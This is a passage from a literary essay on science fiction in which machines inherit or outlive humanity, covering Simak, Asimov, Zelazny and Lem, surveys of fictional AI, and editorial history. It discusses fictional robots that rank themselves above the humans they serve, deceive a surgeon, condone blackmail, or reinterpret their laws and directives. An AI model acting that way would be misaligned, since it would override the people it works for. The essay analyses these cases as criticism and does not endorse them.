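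Del Rey ended "Instinct" in nearly the same way six years earlier, but his robots had spent centuries trying to bring humanity back. Aldiss's machines do not miss humanity. They keep human habits of rank and discard any machine that stops being useful. They plan to govern themselves but abandon the plan when a human gives them an order.

Simak's robot Richard Daniel misses people badly. Telltale Books' *All the Traps of Earth* dates his story to the March 1960 issue of *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*. In Simak (1960), Richard Daniel has served the Barrington family for six hundred years, and the last Barrington has just died. He is listing the contents of the house for auction, with himself as the final item. By law, no robot may keep its memories for more than a hundred years. He blames the law on human vanity, since people would not like to know that a servant might outlive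 them by thousands of years.

A lawyer tells Richard Daniel that he would lose nothing important and would gain a better body and a quicker mind. Richard Daniel answers that his memories are all he has. He escapes by clinging to the outside of a starship, and his unprotected passage through hyperspace leaves him able to see a machine as a diagram and to mend or stop it by thinking. He wonders whether robots, rather than people, were meant to have the mental powers people had long sought. But in a rented room on a planet of robots, he still hears the old house calling him back. Simak returned to this kind of grief in "Epilog", where Jenkins has to leave Webster House.

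Richard Daniel also tells a minister that he sometimes suspects he has a soul, which upsets the minister. The robots in Simak's novel *A Choice of Gods* take this possibility further. Nearly everyone has vanished from the Earth, leaving one household, a Native American tribe and many robots with nobody to serve. According to Science Fiction Ruminations, these robots are the most interesting part of the book. Some have founded a monastery, where they keep up the Christianity that people have let lapse. Others have built a much larger robot mind, called the Project.

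The missing people are alive on distant planets, and after five thousand years they want to come back and exploit the Earth. Simak Bibliography's *A Choice of Gods* reprints Robert Ewald's synopsis, in which the Project makes contact with the Principle, an intelligence at the centre of the galaxy that regards humanity as "a transient factor". Speaking through the Project, the robots tell the returning people that the Earth is part of the Principle's experiment and that they must leave it alone. The robots thus protect the few humans who stayed on Earth from the many who left. The bibliography dates the novel to 1971, but the novel competed for the 1973 Hugo Award, which was for books published in 1972.

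### Minds that miss their bodies

In "Eyes Do More Than See", Asimov gave the same sense of loss to former human beings. According to Wikipedia's *Eyes Do More Than See*, *Playboy* asked several writers in 1964 for very short stories based on a photograph of a clay head without ears. It chose stories by Clarke and Frederik Pohl, among others. Asimov's appeared instead in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* in April 1965.

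Asimov's story takes place about a trillion years after people became patterns of energy. One of them, Ames, wants to enter an art contest with something new, so he gathers thin matter from between the galaxies and shapes it into a head. He labels the nose and eyes as the words come back to him, but cannot remember where the ears go. His friend Brock begs him to stop because the head has reminded her that she was once a woman and knew love. She adds tears to its eyes and flees. Ames then breaks the head in two and flees too.

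Nine years earlier, the narrator of "The Last Question" had called the loss of a separate self a gain. Ames and Brock keep their separate selves and become wretched only when they remember. Brock seems content until Ames shows her the head, and then she asks him why he had to remind her. Forgetting, which Richard Daniel refused, had apparently protected her for hundreds of billions of years. Asimov took the missing ears from *Playboy*'s photograph and added the grief himself.

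The Polish writer Stanisław Lem made comedy out of machines that have inherited human habits. The heroes of *The Cyberiad* (1965) are Trurl and Klapaucius, two robot inventors who travel between robot kingdoms, quarrel, show off and cheat their employers. Humans survive mainly as "palefaces", soft and watery creatures of legend. In a story from Michael Kandel's 1974 English translation, a robot princess announces that she will marry only a paleface, and a prince covers himself in filth to pass for one. These robots have kept love, vanity and court etiquette without needing to remember their origins. Lem treats the princess's passion for humans as a fashionable perversity, making fun of a longing that Simak and Asimov took seriously.

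### Frost and the piece of ice

The machine in Roger Zelazny's "For a Breath I Tarry" wants to become a man. According to Author Wars, the story first appeared in the British magazine *New Worlds* in March 1966. The American magazine *Fantastic* reprinted it that September, and it received a Hugo nomination the next year.

Zelazny's story begins long after humans have died out. They had put a computer called Solcom into orbit to rebuild the Earth after a war, and buried another, Divcom, to take over if the war damaged Solcom. A stray missile damaged Solcom, which then repaired itself. Divcom claims that any damage puts it in charge, but Solcom insists that only irreparable damage does. No humans are left to settle what their instructions meant, so each computer destroys what the other builds.

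Frost, Solcom's deputy in the northern hemisphere, is a silver-blue cube forty feet on a side that sits at the North Pole. His duties take a few hours a day, and he has no orders about the rest of his time, so he takes up Man as a hobby. After a century of digging, his collection includes nine old coins, seventeen buttons and half a toilet seat.

A small wheeled robot named Mordel brings Frost a book on human physiology, and on a later visit tells him that Man did not know measurement. Frost objects that Man could not have built machines without it. Mordel holds up a piece of ice. Frost can tell its composition, weight and temperature at once. A man would need tools to find out any of these, but he would know that the ice is cold. Frost replies that he will know it too once he learns the temperature below which people call things cold. Mordel says that this would only give him another measurement.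 With it, Frost could always predict whether a person would call something cold, but he would still never have felt cold himself.

Frost insists that if a thing exists, it is knowable. Philosophers still disagree about a similar case from 1982, in which Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. If she learns a new fact when she first sees red, Mordel is right that complete measurements leave something out. Some philosophers reply that she gains only an ability, such as the ability to imagine red, or a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. Frost could accept either reply without giving up his principle.

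### Frost's bargain

Mordel, who works for Divcom, offers Frost everything that survives of human culture if Frost will serve Divcom for as long as he functions. Mordel suggests that the service start after a century, then offers longer and longer delays, but Frost will not accept a date. Frost proposes instead to serve Divcom if he ever admits that he cannot become a man. If he succeeds, Divcom will have no claim on him. Mordel points out that Frost could fail and refuse to admit it. Frost answers that he cannot stop himself from drawing a logical conclusion, so Mordel may inspect his mind every fifty years to see whether he has concluded that he cannot succeed.

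The bargain resembles Faust's with the devil and also recalls the Book of Job, because Solcom starts the contest by asking its enemy, "Do you know my servant Frost...?" The 2018 Robotics Through Science Fiction article *For a Breath I Tarry* notes that Zelazny rarely wrote about Christianity or robots but combined them here. The story's title comes from a poem in A. E. Housman's *A Shropshire Lad*, one of the first books Mordel brings.

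Frost reads a hundred to a hundred and fifty books a week for a little over a century, so at least half a million books must have survived. Then he builds himself eyes, ears, a nose and a sense of taste, and watches a sunset in California, which he describes as "Like a sunrise, in reverse." He copies a statue, and Mordel tells him that a copy is not art. He carves a plain cube as a self-portrait. He paints a lake, choosing some of the colours and sizes at random, and Divcom takes nearly a century to decide that this is not art either.

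Frost finally accepts Mordel's premise that feelings depend on a human body but, unlike Mordel, concludes that he needs one. He finds seventeen people frozen in the polar ice, revives some of their cells, grows new bodies and transfers his mind into one of them for five minutes. The man screams, falls off the table, weeps and struggles to say that he is afraid.

Back in his own circuits, Frost complains of light, noise and smells, and of being unable to measure anything. He says he has failed and nothing matters. Divcom claims him at once. But Solcom says that only a man can know fear, and Beta, the controller of the southern hemisphere, asks whether anything but a man can know despair. Then an ancient ore-crusher rolls in. It accidentally killed the last man on Earth and has carried his bones ever since. Because of the bones, every machine must stop and listen to its confession. Frost tells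 it to go away and crush ore, and it obeys him. His admission of failure, which should have lost him the bargain, has helped convince the machines that he won it.

The machines put Frost back into the body against his will because they must now protect his life. When he asks Mordel whether it has any pity, it answers that it knows only measurement and duty. Six months later, Frost divides the Earth between Solcom and Divcom and orders them to cooperate. He tells Beta that he is lonely and offers Beta a pair of hands. In the last line, the pronoun for Beta changes to "her".

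Mordel was right that data would not make Frost feel cold, but Frost was also right that it would help him do so, because he used it to build something that could. Zelazny is less consistent about what the machines lacked beforehand. Frost was eager for books and smashed his first set of senses after the ore-crusher failed to recognize him as a man. Beta could not bear to leave a question unfinished. If those were feelings, the gap between measuring and experiencing was never as wide as Mordel claimed. The machines also judge Frost only by his words and the ore-crusher's obedience, and only Frost says that he failed.

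Before the transfer, Frost asks Solcom what the rebuilding is for, then answers that Man wanted a fit place to live and that a house is no good with nobody in it. Campbell's pilot in "Night" makes much the same complaint about machines with a function and no purpose. Zelazny's solution is to bring back humans. Like Čapek's *R.U.R.*, his story ends with machines about to become a new Adam and Eve, but apart from the ore-crusher's accident, these machines did not kill anyone to reach that point.

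### Who counts as human

Asimov paired two late robot stories in *The Complete Robot* as "Two Climaxes", and called one a menace story and the other a pathos story. In both, a robot has reason to ask what "human" means in the Three Laws.

In the menace story "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), a company called U.S. Robots has failed for two centuries to persuade people to accept robots on Earth. The Machines that ran the world in "The Evitable Conflict" have shut themselves down. They decided that humanity's reliance on them was harmful and that the First Law therefore required them to stop. Keith Harriman, the company's director of research, thinks the remaining difficulty is the Second Law, which makes a robot obey anyone, including children, criminals and fools. His new model, George Ten, can judge people by intelligence, maturity and social responsibility and decide whose orders to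 prefer. Opponents object that no robot has the right to brand one person as inferior to another. By the end, George Ten and an earlier George have applied the same tests to each other. They conclude that they are the best human beings available and that the Laws protect them first.

Andrew Martin, in the pathos story "The Bicentennial Man," spends much of his life asking for the same title. Asimov wrote the story for an anthology that fell through. Liptak, in *The Semisesquicentennial Man*, recounts that Asimov returned the advance and gave the story to the editor Judy-Lynn del Rey. She printed it in *Stellar #2* in February 1976, in time for the United States bicentennial. It won the Hugo, Nebula and Locus awards, and in *The Complete Robot* Asimov called it the best robot story he had written.

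Andrew, the robot in Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man*, is a household servant who happens to be a gifted woodcarver. His owner, Gerald Martin, puts half the earnings in Andrew's name, and Andrew eventually offers him nearly six hundred thousand dollars for his freedom. Martin takes this as an insult and says that a robot does not know what freedom is. His younger daughter, whom Andrew calls Little Miss, answers that she does not know what Andrew feels, but does not know what her father feels either, and asks what more he can want if someone reacts as he does.

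Mordel would have said that she was ignoring what mattered. Asimov had used a similar argument in "A Boy's Best Friend", written in September 1974, in which a boy on the Moon refuses to trade his robot dog for a living one. His father says the living dog will really love him, and the boy replies that nobody knows what is inside a dog. Zelazny's Frost discovers what he was missing, whereas Asimov doubts that anyone could show that Andrew is missing anything.

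The court frees Andrew because his mind is advanced enough to understand freedom and want it, but he remains bound by the Three Laws. Two young men stop him on the road, order him to undress and stand on his head, and discuss ordering him to take himself apart. He would have to do it, because obedience outranks self-preservation. Little Miss's son George rescues him, and the family campaigns for a law against orders that harm robots. The law passes on the day Little Miss dies.

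Andrew then sets out to become as human as possible. He threatens to sue U.S. Robots unless it moves his brain into a lifelike body, and he designs organs that let him breathe and eat. The organs also extend the lives of ageing people and make him famous. The company dislikes his independence so much that it starts building brainless robots controlled by a central computer.

Andrew's lawyers bring a case that they intend to lose. They argue that a man with an artificial heart is no longer human, so people who owe him money don't have to pay. The World Court decides that no number of artificial parts can make a person less human, but it treats a brain of living cells as the test of humanity. Andrew asks why a brain could not be anything capable of a certain level of thought. The Georges classed themselves as human by a similar standard, which makes the legislators' fear of setting a precedent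 seem more reasonable than Andrew thinks.

Andrew concludes that what people really object to is his immortality. They can bear to die because everyone does, but they could not bear a human being who did not. EBSCO's summary gives this as the reason for the refusal, but in the story it is Andrew's own theory, and the official obstacle is his brain. He asks a robot surgeon to operate on him so that his brain will slowly lose its energy. The surgeon may not harm a human being, so Andrew tells it that he is a robot. It then obeys his order to proceed, largely because he looks like a man.

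A congresswoman, Chee Li-hsing, protests that Andrew has broken the Third Law by arranging to die. Andrew replies that he had to choose between the death of his body and the death of his hopes, and that the second would have been the greater death. He stretches the Third Law much as the Machines had stretched the First. He had reasoned this way before, when he allowed his lawyer to blackmail the head of U.S. Robots because it would cause no physical harm. When he asked the lawyer to lie for him, the lawyer remarked that Andrew was getting more human all the time.

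The World President declares Andrew a man on the two-hundredth anniversary of his construction. Andrew dies trying to hold on to the thought that he is a man, but his last thought is of Little Miss. Years earlier, a director of research at U.S. Robots had told him that becoming a man was a puny ambition, since he was already better than one. The ending partly supports that objection. When Li-hsing first asked Andrew which rights he lacked, he named the right to life, and he receives it shortly before he dies.

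Andrew inherits the Martins' money and name after the last human member of the family dies, but he is not humanity's successor, because humanity is thriving when he dies. Jenkins and Richard Daniel also outlive the families they served, and all three think of humanity mostly as a few people they knew.

### Possible reasons for the change

Most of the powerful machines of the 1940s wanted to help people, but Williamson's humanoids and Asimov's Machines had no wish to share their lives. Later, Frost and Andrew wanted to live as humans do, and Richard Daniel could not give up the humans he remembered. The division between the periods is not sharp, since del Rey's robots already wanted humanity to return in a 1952 story, and Aldiss's machines in 1958 wanted only to take over a city. Any explanation of the change is conjecture, but the dates make some guesses more plausible than others.

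New magazines may have helped. *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, founded in 1949, emphasized style and feeling more than Campbell's magazine did, and it printed both Richard Daniel's story and Ames's. None of the stories discussed here first appeared in *Astounding* or *Analog*, which is consistent with a difference in taste but does not show that Campbell would have refused them.

The New Wave, a 1960s movement that brought literary experiment and more interest in inner life to science fiction, probably influenced Zelazny. SF Encyclopedia's *Zelazny, Roger* calls him a leading figure in its American branch but finds no significant connection with the British one. Yet "For a Breath I Tarry" first appeared in *New Worlds*, which its editor, Michael Moorcock, was making the centre of the British movement. The stories of 1958 and 1960 came too early for the New Wave to explain them,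 and it is a doubtful explanation for Simak and Asimov, who had been publishing since the 1930s.

Writers may also have been responding to real computers. By 1966 many people worked near machines that calculated far better than they did and showed no sign of feeling anything. A writer looking for something that still belonged to humans might well have chosen sensation or grief. Zelazny worked from 1962 to 1969 for the Social Security Administration, which used computers heavily. His two machines that fight for thousands of years over the wording of a directive could easily be an office joke, but that is a guess. Andrew's story fits this explanation less well, because his feelings are never the obstacle.

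Andrew's legal campaign more plausibly reflects the civil rights movement. He asks whether the judge would wish to be a slave, and Li-hsing compares him to groups of people who had to fight for full human rights. Asimov wrote those lines about a decade after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for a book meant to mark the anniversary of the Declaration of Independence, which states that all men are created equal.

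## How rare these stories were, and whether editors were the cause

Nobody has counted the stories in which a kindly successor inherits from humanity. Scholars have surveyed fiction about computers, robots and artificial intelligence several times, but they asked other questions, such as whether the machines threaten people or what people hope to get from them. Their surveys give some idea of how common the rival plots were, but allow only a rough guess at how common peaceful succession was.

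### Surveys of fictional machines

Marcia Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, grouped 28 works of fiction by theme in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, an article in the December 1962 issue of the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*. She found that the old fear of machines turning on their makers no longer seemed to be a major theme. She thought more of the stories reminded readers that people were still responsible for creative work, for good or evil uses of computers, and for giving them careful instructions.

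Ascher gave no totals, but her headings allow a count. She discusses seven of the 28 works under the domination or destruction of man by machines, and another seven under the three headings about human responsibility. In the other fourteen, computers run elections, play chess, write advertisements or are part of the background. Threatening machines were therefore a minority in her sample, but stories about responsibility were no more common. The threats are also milder than the headings suggest. Three of the four domination stories date from 1926 or earlier, and in her descriptions of the three destruction stories, no machine sets out to kill people. In one of these, a computer tells the United Nations that the year 2200 will see "One world under God", and reveals under further questioning that *Homo sapiens* will be extinct.

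None of the 28 works has a benevolent machine heir, but Ascher's selection made that likely. She left out robots, which excluded most of Simak and del Rey. Six of the works had appeared in *Computers and Automation* itself. Her list also lacks "The Last Question" and "The Evitable Conflict", although both concern computers, and she said that her examination was not all-inclusive.

Patricia Warrick's *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980) covers robots and computers in 225 stories and novels published between 1930 and 1977. Warrick chose 33 characteristics, or "descriptors", for a computer to analyse. She divided the fictional worlds into three kinds. An isolated system has one or two characters and a single problem. A closed system is a static society, usually a dystopia in modern science fiction. An open system changes as its characters explore and learn, and people and machines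 can get along in it. Warrick preferred the open kind. According to the publisher's summary, which xirdalium's *cybernetic science fiction* reprints, she ends the book by condemning the pessimism and poor science in much of the writing after the Second World War. Asimov, by contrast, wrote in 1981 that optimism had prevailed over pessimism in science fiction until 1959.

Brian Attebery, who reviewed Warrick's book in 1981, objected that readers never see the method at work. Warrick names only a few of the descriptors, including the date, the setting, the use of the computer and the method of plot development, which is generally classed as conflict, puzzle-solving or other. Attebery also wanted to know what values each side in a conflict stood for, and whether the conflict was resolved or merely stopped. A reader would need these details to distinguish a robot that seized the world from one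 that remained after humans were gone. SF Encyclopedia's *Warrick, Patricia S* calls the study impressively thorough. Asimov also praised it, but he was not a neutral judge because it concentrates on his own work.

Even a complete count of optimistic and pessimistic stories would not settle the question, because a story about succession can be both. *City* is pessimistic about people but portrays their dogs with great affection. In Campbell's "The Last Evolution", nearly all life on Earth dies, but the hero believes this is for the best.

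Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, some of them non-fiction, and grouped what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear: living much longer and losing one's identity; living without work and becoming redundant; having machines satisfy every desire and people no longer needing one another; and gaining power over others and facing an uprising by the machines that provide it. All four hopes are for living people, so the scheme doesn't cover someone who is glad that a machine will carry on after humans are gone. Clarke's monolith builders would presumably count under long life, and the little people of "Twilight" under redundancy.

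In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people in Britain about these eight ideas, noting that the scheme describes Western narratives in English. They described the uprising as the possibility that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Forty-five per cent of respondents were concerned by this possibility and 7 per cent were excited by it. Asimov's AC would count as an uprising under that wording, although it never turns against anyone.

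Recent studies use language models to cover more books. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a model list the decisions that robots and AIs make in 824 works, including films, television series and 95 scientific books. They report that only 21.2 per cent of the fictional decisions agreed with human values, based on 51 questions about six works. These works include *R.U.R.*, *The Terminator* and a non-fiction book, *Superintelligence*, and three people supplied the human judgments. In a broader tally of 13,058 moments from 783 works, the most common reasons for the machines' bad decisions were misread directives (14.8 per cent) and utilitarian calculation (14.6 per cent), while self-preservation accounted for 5.1 per cent. These reasons seem closer to Williamson's humanoids than to Čapek's robots, but the evidence is only suggestive because the model worked from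 memory and sometimes got plots wrong.

Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2025), in *Estranged Predictions*, used the texts of 336 science fiction works and 700 general novels. They blanked out words such as "human", "animal" and "machine" and had a language model guess the missing words. When the missing word was "machine", 25.8 per cent of the guesses in science fiction were machines of some kind, against 30.2 per cent in the general novels. For "human" the figures were 54.0 and 56.5 per cent, too close to count as a difference. Science fiction writers more often put machines where the model predicts something else, but they use "human" much as other novelists do. Because the study measures word use within sentences, stories about benevolent machine heirs and stories about murderous robots could give the same results. Michaud (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle et science-fiction*, traces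 technophobic, technophile and ambivalent portrayals of AI in about forty films made since the 1960s, but these categories also differ from succession.

### What the magazines printed

A common explanation for the shortage is that Campbell, who ran the most important magazine, disliked stories in which humanity was superseded. He did reject Simak's story about the ants and early versions of two Clarke novels. The table sorts the magazine stories described so far by where they first appeared. The middle column lists stories in which people have died out, left or changed into something else, or nearly so, and a successor has taken their place. The right-hand column lists stories in which the succession is still to come, or in which powerful or devoted non-humans live alongside people.

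| Magazine | A successor in humanity's place | Guardians, companions and successions still to come |
|---|---|---|
| *Amazing Stories* | "The Last Evolution" (1932) | |
| *Astounding* before Campbell | "Night" (1935) | "Twilight" (1934) |
| *Astounding* under Campbell | "Hobbies" (1946), "Aesop" (1947), "Instinct" (1952) | "Farewell to the Master" (1940), "City", "Huddling Place", "Census", "Desertion" (all 1944), "Paradise" (1946), "With Folded Hands" (1947), "...And Searching Mind" (1948), "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) |
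| *Startling Stories* | | "Against the Fall of Night" (1948) |
| *Famous Fantastic Mysteries* and *New Worlds* | | "Guardian Angel" (1950, two versions) |
| *Fantastic Adventures* | "The Trouble with Ants" (1951) | |
| *Science Fiction Quarterly* | "The Last Question" (1956) | |
| *Infinity Science Fiction* | "Who Can Replace a Man?" (1958) | |
| *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* | "Eyes Do More Than See" (1965) | "All the Traps of Earth" (1960) |
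| *New Worlds* | "For a Breath I Tarry" (1966) | |
| *Galaxy* | | |

This is a hand-picked list of 23 stories, most of them famous, and it leaves out work that first appeared in books. A reader who went through every issue of every magazine would certainly find more. Anthologists have also reprinted *Astounding* heavily, so its stories are easier to find than those of its rivals.

With those warnings, Campbell appears to have been the main buyer of such stories. He bought twelve of the 23 on the list and three of the ten in the middle column, where no other editor bought more than one. But seven of his twelve belong to a single series by Simak, and the heirs in "Hobbies" and "Aesop" are dogs with robot helpers. Of the twelve, only "Instinct" has machines alone taking humanity's place.

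If *Astounding* ran about five stories a month, Campbell printed some 850 between late 1937 and January 1952. The three in the list's middle column are about one in 280 of these. Even if the list includes only one in ten of the stories of succession he printed, they would make up less than 4 per cent of the total.

*The (Manufactured) Human in U.S. Science Fiction, 1938-1950* (Kavetsky, 2014) gives another reason to doubt that Campbell's magazine was hostile to machines. Kavetsky, who read *Astounding*'s fiction alongside readers' letters and amateur magazines, found that its stories in the early 1940s were steadily optimistic about robots, androids and other manufactured beings, and that ordinary humans often caused the trouble. Later stories contained more about the dangers, but still presented advanced technology favorably as long as it was paired with a logical person, nearly always a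 man. An editor with that preference would welcome stories about friendly robots but might be less interested in stories about robots on their own.

The list allows a rough test of the Campbell theory. From 1950 *Astounding* had to compete for the best writers with *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* and the newly founded *Galaxy*. If Campbell had been holding back succession stories, they should have appeared in those two magazines. Only one story on the list did, in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* in 1965. The middle column has two stories from the 1940s, four from the 1950s and two from the 1960s. Many more magazines were buying science fiction by the 1950s, so despite the small rise in that decade, the stories may have become rarer as a share of everything published.

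Campbell went on editing until 1971, but nothing on the list appeared in his magazine after January 1952. He was still publishing stories about thinking machines. Eight of the stories in Ascher's survey come from *Astounding*, and seven of those date from 1952 to 1959. He may have tired of humanity's departure as a subject, or Simak and Asimov may have had more places to sell their stories. With so few stories, the gap could also be an accident of selection.

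Campbell may still have kept writers from starting stories about benevolent machine heirs. Asimov gave up writing about rival species for years to avoid arguing with him. A writer who dropped an idea about machine heirs for the same reason would have left no manuscript or rejection slip, so this version of the theory is hard to refute, and also hard to support without a letter or memoir in which a writer admits doing this.

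### Conflict, human characters and the Three Laws

The demands of storytelling explain the scarcity better than Campbell's influence does. A revolt gives a writer two sides, a danger and a climax, whereas a peaceful succession removes the most obvious source of conflict. Sermanet and colleagues observe that science fiction often revolves around conflict, and suspect that the need to sell people an interesting experience has shaped its robots. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the researcher Beth Singler calls dystopia the big problem with AI in fiction, but concedes that it can be fun.

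Writers who left out a machine revolt needed another source of tension. Campbell used alien invaders, Zelazny used a wager, and Asimov left one question unanswered for ten trillion years of story time. These are good solutions, but each is hard to reuse in another story.

Fiction from the 1960s supports this explanation. Writers had a wider choice of editors and no longer depended on Campbell, yet Franklin finds that stories about machines wiping out or replacing humanity flourished. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), a computer takes control of the world. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), three military supercomputers merge, kill nearly everybody and keep five people alive to torture.

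The need for conflict cannot be the whole explanation, because people can fight one another over an obedient machine. In Poul Anderson's "Sam Hall", one of the stories Ascher discusses, a programmer brings down a dictatorship by planting an imaginary rebel in its computer records. In Michael Shaara's "2066: Election Day", a computer selects the American president, and the few men who understand it have learned how to fool it. Neither story has a rebellious machine, but both need people to create the conflict.

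A story set after the succession has few people or none, which may be the greater difficulty, because readers usually follow a character whose wishes they can share. Every story in the middle column of the table has such a character, or something close. Campbell's pilot visits from the past, del Rey's robots grow a man, and Frost becomes a man. Even "The Last Question" has people in most of its scenes. Similarly, according to SF Encyclopedia, stories in which computers become self-aware inevitably tend to put human concerns at the centre.

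It is less certain how far readers insisted on this. "Aesop" did very well in *Astounding*'s reader votes, although its heroes are a robot and some talking animals. Such characters may have been harder for writers, who had to make them interesting, than for readers.

Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are a weaker explanation. The anthologist Groff Conklin, quoted by Ascher, wrote in 1954 that their wide adoption had strengthened the idea of the robot as a "nonrebelling servant". A servant needs somebody to serve, so the Laws might have kept writers from thinking about what came after humans. But eight of the ten succession stories in the table are later than the Laws. Kanta Dihal, in the University of Cambridge article, calls the Laws a storytelling device, and they were useful for this kind of story. A robot that cannot rebel can inherit the Earth only if its masters die or leave, as they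 do in Simak, del Rey and Aldiss.

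## Which human values the successors keep

A robot that cannot rebel may still preserve nothing human after its masters are gone. The table lists answers to the four questions for eight successors. Williamson's humanoids are guardians rather than heirs because people still live under them, but they make nearly all the decisions that people used to make. "Twilight" ends before anyone has built its machine with curiosity, so the answers for that machine come from the sequel, "Night".

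| Successor | Remembers humans? | Keeps their moral rules? | Pursues ends they set? | Keeps love, art, curiosity and individuality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell's curious machines | Yes | Partly: they are good hosts but may have let humanity die | Yes | Curiosity only |
| Williamson's humanoids | Yes, since people are still there | One rule, applied without limit | Yes as worded, no as meant | No, and they take these things from people |
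| Simak's Dogs | Only in legends that most of their scholars doubt | Yes, and better than humans did | Partly | Yes |
| Jenkins | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, including grief |
| The Lopers | Yes | Doubtful | No | Yes, more intensely than before |
| The Overmind | No sign of it | No | No | Nothing a parent would recognize |
| Asimov's AC | Yes | Apparently | Yes | Unclear |
| Zelazny's Frost | Yes | Hardly tested | Yes | Yes, once he has a body |

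Most of the machines do well on memory and purpose, which may require only a good archive and clear orders. The successors that do best on the fourth question mostly have living bodies, and Frost has to move into one. Jenkins is the exception. He is a robot who grieves, and Simak does not explain how he can.

Machines can preserve human art without appreciating it. In Campbell's "Twilight", the city machines light the gardens with a rose-silver glow that people learned to make five million years earlier and have since forgotten how to make. When the visitor walks into one hall, music and moving colours start up for their first audience in three hundred thousand years. The machines have preserved the art of humanity's best period more faithfully than humanity did, but none of them listens to it, so it is of use only if somebody comes along who can enjoy it.

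### A rule that people preached and broke

The Dogs' Canons forbid killing, and the Dogs obey them for thousands of years. Sýkora concludes that the Dogs fulfil ideals that humans held but never reached. The Dogs are more faithful to human values than humans were if values are what a people believes to be right, but they have replaced human values with better ones if values are what a people reliably acts on.

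The first view is closer to how people ordinarily talk. A man who thinks lying is wrong, and sometimes lies, still values honesty. If his daughter never lies, nobody says she has rejected his principles. On this view, the ban on killing passed from people to Dogs, and the Dogs added only their obedience to it. Even the obedience had a precedent, since in a passage Sýkora quotes, Simak writes that by Tyler Webster's time killing had played no part in settling human affairs for over a thousand years.

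But the Dogs also changed the rule against killing. Most people who have preached it meant only the killing of people and still ate meat, whereas the Canons protect even rabbits and fleas. This extension could be called a natural development, since humans have also extended their moral rules to beings they once left out, such as slaves and foreigners. Giving up self-defence is harder to explain that way, because nearly every human version of the rule allows it, yet the Dogs do without it when faced with the ants. The Dogs therefore keep the part of the rule that people mostly agreed on and add the rest themselves.

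The Dogs may also not be following a moral rule at all. A reader's note on Open Library describes them as bred not to kill, which would make their restraint closer to a sheepdog's training than to a principle. Simak's word "Canons" suggests teaching instead. But Jenkins keeps the method of poisoning ants to himself, so the Dogs never have to choose whether to use it and can hardly take credit for refusing. In an online discussion, *City Question 7*, one reader objects that withholding the method was also a choice, that it let one group push out another, and that there was nothing noble in it.

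### Passing on values by keeping away

Jon Webster made a similar choice on a larger scale when he sealed Geneva. He hoped the Dogs would achieve something humanity had missed, so it is odd to think of him as passing on human values.

By then, few human values were left to pass on. According to Simak Bibliography's *Hobbies*, government, law, commerce, religion and the family had vanished, along with people's sense of purpose and desire to achieve. Vredenburgh, in Black Gate, quotes Simak's summary, "Man gave up trying. Man enjoyed himself." The people of Geneva would themselves do badly on the four questions. They remember humanity, and Webster is writing a history of the city, but they have given up humanity's purposes. The sleepers in the tanks have dreams instead of friends.

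Webster could safely keep away from the Dogs because they still had Jenkins to teach them. His absence would keep them from copying his faults, but they had to learn decency from someone, and Jenkins had learned his idea of it from the Websters.

Webster withdrew to protect the Dogs' way of life, but with no people to meet, they came to doubt that people had ever existed. They also inherited the rule against killing without the experience behind it. Humans condemned killing after doing a great deal of it, whereas a pup has to ask what a war is. A teacher can pass on good conduct by hiding the alternative, but the pupil may then not understand what the rule is for or when it might have an exception. When keeping the rule means losing the whole Earth, a robot weighs the choice for the Dogs.

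### The question and the people who asked it

AC pursues a single human purpose until after the end of time and then achieves it. Whether this would have satisfied the people who set the purpose depends on which of Asimov's two versions of the question they meant. AC fully answers the one about entropy, but the other is whether mankind itself will be able to make the Sun young again. The answer to that might be yes if the minds that fused with AC still exist inside it; otherwise, AC did it without mankind.

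Whether the askers survive matters more because of why they asked. Jerrodd wanted his daughters to stop crying, and Zee Prime did not want to die. If both are gone, a new universe does not help them. AC is then like an executor who finishes building a hospital years after the death of the patient who paid for it. Later patients may be very glad of the hospital, but it fulfills the donor's wish only if he simply wanted it built, not if he hoped to be cured there.

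The story also leaves unclear whether AC enjoys anything. In the first scene, Multivac idles with "contented lazy clickings" and has earned its vacation. This is probably a joke, and the narrator describes no such pleasure in the later computers. The narrator does describe AC as conscious, and AC plans the new universe carefully, but it expresses no delight at having found the answer.

### The Lopers and Bostrom's posthumans

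The Lopers in "Desertion" keep what AC may lack. Sýkora quotes a passage from the story next to one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what present-day humans could reach without new technology. He considers the capacities to stay healthy and active, to think, and to feel. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people. He leaves aside the costs, risks and effects on society.

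In the passage that Sýkora chose, Bostrom asks readers to imagine that they have just turned 170 and that every day is a joy. They have invented new art forms, they speak a language that can express thoughts no unaltered human could have, and their music is to Mozart as Mozart is to bad Muzak. Soon after leaving the dome, Simak's Fowler thinks more sharply, feels more deeply alive, and glimpses mysteries beyond human imagination. He concludes that human bodies were poorly equipped for thinking and may have lacked senses that true knowledge requires. Both writers promise beauty as well as understanding, but neither can say what the new thoughts are about.

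The likeness is real, but Sýkora's quotation leaves out the next sentence, in which Bostrom's posthumans are ready to feel for anyone who suffers misfortune and to work hard to help. They also belong to a large voluntary organization that tries to reduce the suffering of wild animals without disrupting nature. In this they sound more like the Dogs than the Lopers. The five men who went out before Fowler never told their colleagues that they were safe, and Fowler took five years to come back. Bostrom grants that the change could be bad for a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who does not want him to become posthuman. But he expects most people to be able to keep their commitments and to carry out their projects better with greater abilities, whereas Simak's Lopers gain the abilities and lose interest in their project.

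Bostrom also lists seven conditions under which a person would be most likely to survive the change as the same person:

- The new capacities add to the old ones and do not replace them.
- The change is gradual.
- The person chooses each step freely and competently.
- The person can still use the old capacities from time to time.
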